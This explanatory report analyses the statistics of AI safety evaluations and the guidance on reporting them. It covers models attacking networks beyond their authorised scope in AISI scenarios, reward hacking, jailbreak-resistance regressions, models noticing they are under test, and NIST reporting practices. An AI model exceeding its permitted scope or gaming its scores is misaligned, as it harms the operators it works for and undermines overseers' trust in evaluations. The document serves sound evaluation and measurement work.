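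An uncertain total matters less here than the repetition. Five runs of one scenario are related cases, so the interval depends on how far they agree:

| Assumption | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| All 450 runs are independent | 25% to 34% | 4% to 9% |
| Runs of the same scenario always agree, leaving 90 cases | 21% to 39% | 3% to 13% |

The intervals do not overlap even under the more cautious assumption, so the models do differ on scenarios like these. The zero for GPT-5.5 is much weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If that set were the ten scenarios run five times each, the upper limit would be 6% if the 50 runs were treated as independent and 26% if they were treated as only ten cases.

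Language models graded the runs, using instructions that the researchers refined and checked against human review. The researchers also classified the stages of each attack by hand. A grading error rate of 1% would hardly affect the comparison between rates of 6% and 29%.

The two largest sources of bias work in opposite directions. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still preparing an attack, which lowers the measured rates. Astra's remarks about the simulation may mean that other bias raises them. Souly and colleagues saw such remarks more often from Astra than from the older models, but they cannot say how much of the difference between models this explains.

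Astra's rate depended on the exact wording of the instructions. The researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten scenarios they had set aside: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The rate fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The standard instructions listed the permitted networks but did not explicitly rule out everything else. The phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline therefore fits the 4 runs in 49 better than the 29.2%.

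These results and those from the replayed traffic, where Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol, can both be right because they describe different conditions. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but "better aligned" needs a stated mix of tasks. Astra's misbehaviour rate was about 7 per 10,000 lower than Sol's on everyday coding tasks and about 23 percentage points higher in AISI's scenarios. If the two kinds of failure were equally serious, Astra would do worse overall once more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios. That figure is only an illustration, because the failures are not equally serious and AISI tested without OpenAI's cyber filters.

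### Jailbreak resistance in the newest system card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the card's overview, where OpenAI reports regressions in jailbreak resistance and says it responded by adjusting when both models refuse high-risk requests.

The condition, a high-risk request combined with a jailbreak, is still broad. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested fixed jailbreaks separately from attacks that unfold over several turns, and a model can get worse on one without changing on the other. The overview's statement has no denominator, judge or interval, so it supports only a claim about direction. That claim is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The statement also describes the models before the adjustment, and thezvi considers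 the problem only partly fixed.

To judge the size of the regression, a reader needs the number of attempts and goals behind it. If successful attacks rose from 1% to 2% of independent attempts, a test would need about 2,300 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that, of the models evaluated as coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. It also states that Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The finding therefore describes the model without the safeguards that are in place when customers use it.

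The outside testing company Gray Swan did test GPT-6.2 Astra for a different failure, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Astra's rate was 0.8% across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested. That average could come from a rate of 20% in one scenario and zero in the other 24. In that case, the 95% interval for the share of scenarios that produce failures would run from 0.1% to 20%.

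### What a report on adverse inputs must state

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models, in January 2026. The guide covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). An international document from July by NAAIMES (2026), a network for AI measurement, does not cover attacks by testers, the testing of agents or the interpretation of results.

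Much of what an adverse test needs is already in NIST's draft. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, goes through its practices and proposes additions, including repeated runs as a basic requirement and the reporting of worst cases. The right-hand column follows their account:

| A report on adverse inputs must state | What NIST's draft asks for |
|---|---|
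| The condition, and when the evaluator fixed it | Clear objectives and a benchmark that suits them. Measuring worst-case behaviour is an "emerging practice" |
| The system's version, instructions, tools and active safeguards | Documented settings, with attention to how far results depend on the prompt |
| Failures, cases and independent sources of cases, for each model | Overall results, and preferably results for each item |
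| Runs per case, and the rule for combining them | A choice of the number of runs, weighing cost against uncertainty |
| The judge, and its error rates at the observed failure rate | Checks for bugs in the evaluation |
| An interval that allows for related cases | A statistical analysis covering variation between items and between outputs |
| How severe the failures were | The researchers ask NIST to add this |
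| Signs that the model recognised the test | Release of transcripts, an emerging practice that would let others look for such signs |
| The prevalence and its source, or a statement that it is unknown | Claims qualified to match the evidence |
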